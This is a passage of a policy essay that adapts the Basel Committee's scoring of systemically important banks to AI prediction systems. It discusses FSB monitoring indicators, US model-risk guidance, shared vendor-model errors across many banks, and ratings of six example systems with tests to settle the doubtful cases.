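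### How supervisors score a bank

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulators, sets out the method in *Global systemically important banks*. The committee first published the method in 2011, and its main features haven't changed since, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *The G-SIB framework*. Banks that score above a cutoff must fund themselves with more of their owners' money, which can absorb losses. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* reports that the 2025 list contained 29 banks.

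The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely it is to fail. It has five categories, each weighted 20%, and the right-hand column below lists what each might measure for a prediction system.

| Category | What regulators measure at a bank | Counterpart for a prediction system |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, roughly everything it has lent, invested or promised | People and decisions that rely on the model or close copies |
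| Interconnectedness | What it owes other financial firms, what they owe it, and the securities it has issued | Other systems that use its output automatically |
| Substitutability | Its part in payments, safekeeping of investors' assets, underwriting and trading | Users with no other forecast they could switch to in time |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets without a reliable market price, and securities it may sell | Interactions that operators can't foresee |
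| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | Countries that rely on it |

For each indicator, regulators divide a bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks, then multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the exposures in the sample gets 300 points for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores. The cutoff is 130, and every further 100 points puts a bank in a higher group with a larger capital requirement.

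In 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision found that substitutability had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or safekeeping, so it capped that category at 500. Suppose a bank scores 300 for size, 400 for interconnectedness, 100 for complexity, 200 for cross-border activity and 800 for substitutability. The cap lowers its average score from 360 to 300, which puts it one group lower.

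Because of the cap, a firm that handled every payment in the sample but was negligible in the other four categories would score only 100 and miss the cutoff. Regulators could still use their judgement to add it to the list, but they are supposed to do so only in exceptional cases. The cap would be a bad mistake for prediction systems, because a forecast error does much of its damage when nobody has a second forecast to compare it with.

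### What a bank's score leaves out

Some features of the method would transfer well to models. Regulators score a whole banking group, so a bank can't look less important by dividing itself into subsidiaries. A single score could likewise cover every copy of a model and every version that customers have adapted. The method also leaves out the likelihood of failure, which makes sense at this stage because a model's good record leads more people to depend on it. Someone deciding how much to spend on precautions would still need to estimate how often the model fails.

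Nearly all the bank indicators are amounts of money, so they are fairly easy to compare. Prediction systems differ much more in what is at stake in each decision. An equally weighted score could rank a missile-warning system used by one country's officers below a music service with 500 million listeners. A score for prediction systems would need to multiply together the number of people affected and the severity of the harm each could suffer, instead of averaging separate ratings.

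The interconnectedness indicators also leave out speed. They measure how much banks owe one another but not how quickly losses pass between them. Two forecasts that each feed fifty other systems would get the same score even if one gave people six hours to react and the other six seconds.

The scores are shares of a total, so they rank banks against one another but don't show whether banking as a whole has become more dangerous. Under the same scoring, each flood model's share could stay the same even if every flood office replaced its hydrologists with models in the same year. And because each bank gets its own score, a hundred small banks with nearly identical positions would all look unimportant, although they could fail together, as similar hedge funds lost money together in August 2007.

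### What supervisors want to know about shared AI

Banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish the figures behind their scores, but suppliers of prediction models have no such duty, so authorities would first have to collect the data. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes what they could collect. The board, which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, designed most of the indicators below for generative AI that firms get from outside suppliers, but they would also work for prediction models that firms buy.

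| What to judge | Meaning | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Whether a failure could seriously impair a firm's survival, critical operations or ability to meet key legal duties | Registers of critical AI services, and services named in firms' recovery plans |
| Concentration | Reliance on one supplier or a few | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or on closely connected ones |
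| Substitutability | How easily firms could switch | Cost and time of switching, and number of competing suppliers |
| Systemic importance | Effect on many firms or the whole system | Share of the sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations use outside AI |
| Market correlation | Whether AI leads firms to act alike | Number of firms using each common model or dataset, and how autonomously models trade |

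Adding switching time to the bank method is useful because supervisors can compare it with the time before harm occurs. A bank may have a substitute for its fraud model, but if switching takes three months, the substitute won't be available when the model fails.

Counting suppliers can mislead, though, because a market that looks more concentrated can be better protected if its models' errors are less correlated. Suppose ten equally large banks each build their own risk model, and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula for the farmers' shared errors, the ten models are equivalent to about 1.2 models with unrelated errors. If five of the banks instead bought one vendor's model and five bought another's, and the two vendors' errors were unrelated, the banks would have the equivalent of two.

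The Financial Stability Board treats correlation separately from concentration, but can measure it only indirectly. Direct measures, such as stress-test results or a measure of how AI models interact, are "not currently available". The Board also reports little evidence so far that correlations caused by AI affect markets. This is only mildly reassuring, because few authorities collect data that could reveal such an effect.

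One promising approach is to study what happens when a shared tool stops working. The board cites Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with differences in trading volume, price volatility and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. An outage can show how much traders rely on a tool, but not what would happen if it stayed online and gave them all the same wrong answer.

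The data have other gaps. In the board's early 2025 survey of its members, fewer than half of the 28 respondents collected AI data every year, and none collected it more often. When firms modify a supplier's model, some report it as the supplier's and others as their own. Many AI suppliers are outside the reach of financial regulators. Authorities that ask which AI services are critical tend to rely on each firm's own answer.

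In Britain, outside suppliers provided 33% of financial firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of those that firms named, up from 18%. Firms rated only about 16% of the bought-in uses as highly material, but each firm judged only the importance to itself, so a supervisor can't infer from this figure what would happen if one supplier's model failed at every firm using it.

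In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed 12 practices for financial firms. The final version appeared on 15 October, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the practices. Four of these non-binding practices concern how a firm governs AI as a whole. The other eight cover particular systems, including how to assess their risks, supervise them and manage dependence on suppliers.

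The practices are meant to be proportionate. Large, complex and interconnected firms that use AI in critical functions may need stronger versions, while small firms can adopt only the relevant ones. This is sensible for a risk that stays inside one firm but works badly for a shared model, because five hundred small lenders could each justify light checks on the same product.

### Why reviewing one bank at a time misses a shared error

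In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on banks' models. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) ties scrutiny to a model's "materiality", which combines exposure (how much the output affects the bank's business) with purpose, such as managing financial risk or meeting a legal requirement. If a model matters little, a bank may only need to list it and watch for changes. A model behind a large loan portfolio calls for more rigorous testing, and for critical review by experts who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made.

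Materiality is a better guide to a narrow model's danger than training compute. Under this criterion, the same model can be trivial at one bank and vital at another, and an accurate model can be risky because a bank misuses it. But the guidance covers only complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. That would include portfolio insurance, because its models used options theory, but probably not the selling algorithm of May 2010, because it followed a fixed rule.

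The Federal Reserve also advises banks to assess their models' combined risk, including errors that could affect several models because they share data, assumptions or methods, but this advice concerns the models within one bank. Suppose 40 banks each have assets of $25 billion and equity of $2.5 billion, and each uses the same vendor's model to approve $5 billion of mortgages. The model underestimates losses by 4% of the amount lent, so each bank loses an unexpected $200 million, or 8% of its equity. The loss is serious, but the bank can survive it. To get its equity back to 10% of its assets without raising new equity, each bank has to shrink by $1.8 billion.

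One bank could do this without much effect on the economy, because its customers could borrow elsewhere. If all 40 do it, together they shrink by $72 billion. Buyers then struggle to get mortgages, house prices may fall, and some borrowers the model rated correctly may also default. Each bank could have reviewed the model competently and still missed this danger, because it may not know who else bought the model.

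These banks are also smaller than the ones the guidance is mainly meant for, which have more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors do not criticize even large banks merely for departing from the guidance, although regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents.

Reviewing banks one at a time has advantages. A bank knows how it uses a model, and if it finds an error, the vendor can correct it for every customer. If regulators made the 40 banks use different models, some would end up with worse ones. But regulators could identify the shared model without forcing any bank to give it up. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, so a regulator could collect the vendor, data source and loan volume for the most important ones and add up the loans that depend on each product. Here, that would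 show that $200 billion of mortgages depend on one product.

### Sharper criteria from research

Research on feedback and shared error offers more exact criteria, though each covers only one way a system can do harm. Perdomo and colleagues' condition for retraining to settle is that ε is below γ/β. When ε grows with the number of users, this condition sets a limit on the number of users. The bottled-water forecast would reach that limit at 20,000 readers, so the website should have checked for problems before then. Even below the limit, a stable forecast can cause harm.

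Belgaid's criterion for shared error is a threshold for λ, the weight of the harm that users cause in common. The threshold shows when a few users should switch to a second-best model. Belgaid assumes that this harm grows smoothly, so the threshold would understate the danger in a power grid that copes well until its reserves run out.

Two broader proposals include no numbers. Critch and Russell's advice that a system should typically act more cautiously the more copies are running applies to both feedback and shared error, but a developer would have to decide how much more cautiously. Kasirzadeh's systems analysis is broader still and gives investigators a procedure, but it doesn't specify the level of risk at which a regulator should step in.

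### Six systems under three tests

The table below applies three tests to six systems. A system meets the EU's generality test if it can perform a wide range of tasks, and the purpose test if the law lists its intended use as high-risk. The systemic-importance test borrows from the Basel method. It rates the damage a system's failure would do to everything that depends on it, however unlikely the failure, and counts all close copies as one system. A failure can be an outage or a wrong answer that people believe. The comparison and ratings are original, and no regulator has endorsed them.

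| System | Generality test | Purpose test | Systemic importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI weather model | No | No | High if warnings depend on it alone, moderate if forecasters also use independent models |
| Grid-imbalance forecaster | No | No in the May draft, arguable since the July amendment | High if the response to an error could exceed the grid's reserves, otherwise low |
| Market risk model | No | No | High if many indebted firms use similar ones, low for one small fund |
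| Engagement ranker | No | No | Uncertain, because its reach is huge but the damage is disputed |
| Missile-warning system | No | Outside the law, which excludes purely military AI | Very high |
| Toxicity predictor | No | No | Low |

None of the six systems is general, and at most one meets the purpose test. Bank supervisors still examine market risk models, a separate EU law covers the largest platforms, and armed forces have their own procedures for warning systems. But each authority looks only at its own field, so none is likely to notice when a lightly supervised system in one field has become more dangerous than a heavily supervised one in another.

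The weather model's systemic importance depends on the systems around it, which the purpose test mostly ignores. If a budget cut leads a weather service to retire its physics-based model, the AI model's rating rises from moderate to high, even though its developer has done nothing. Developers would reasonably object to new duties that result from a customer's decision. It would be fairer to give those duties to the weather service, which made the decision and can reverse it.

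The purpose test protects individuals better than a systemic test does. One college's admissions software would rate close to zero for systemic importance, yet an applicant it wrongly rejects has as much at stake as one wrongly rejected by a national system. If a regulator replaced the purpose test with a systemic one, the college's applicants would lose this protection.

The toxicity predictor rates low because little depends on it. If it failed, some drug projects would lose time and money, and laboratory tests would probably catch most of the errors. The danger is that it could work well for someone looking for poisons. If several equally good predictors are free to download, the failure of one matters less, but misuse becomes harder to prevent. Tools like this need a separate assessment based on their subject matter, as in the index of biological tools.

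### Measurements that would settle the doubtful cases

The weather model's rating depends on whether forecasters would catch its errors. To test this, a weather service could have forecasters replay past storms using the original physics-based forecasts alongside AI forecasts deliberately altered to understate the storms, and count how often they still issue a warning in time. If they nearly always do, the moderate rating is right. If they usually follow the AI model, running a second model adds little safety. The replays should include the most violent storms, because a check that works on ordinary days may fail on those.

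For the grid forecaster, the operator needs to know how many megawatts companies release for each megawatt of forecast shortage. In the invented example, a false shortage of 300 megawatts led companies to release 1,000, or about 3.3 megawatts for each megawatt forecast. If the response stays proportional and the reserves can absorb 600 megawatts, any false shortage above 180 megawatts could cause trouble. The operator could then check how often the forecaster has been wrong by that much. A year or two without such an error wouldn't rule out one in unusual weather.

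Supervisors could test market risk models together by asking every large firm to run its own model on the same sudden fall in prices and report what it would have to sell. The supervisors would then estimate how far the combined sales would lower prices. For the invented funds that borrowed nine-tenths of their money, selling grew from round to round if the first round lowered prices by more than 2.5%. Supervisors would need to repeat the test regularly, because firms can later borrow more or adopt more similar models.

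The engagement ranker is the hardest case. Most experiments have changed individual users' feeds for weeks or months while their friends' feeds stayed the same. A better test would change the ranking for whole towns for a year or two and compare them with similar towns. If the towns' measured averages for polarization typically vary by 0.1 standard deviations, 100 towns in each group would usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. Users couldn't easily opt out, which is a serious objection. But platforms already change their rankings for entire countries, and they could learn a lot by introducing the next change in some towns a year before the others.
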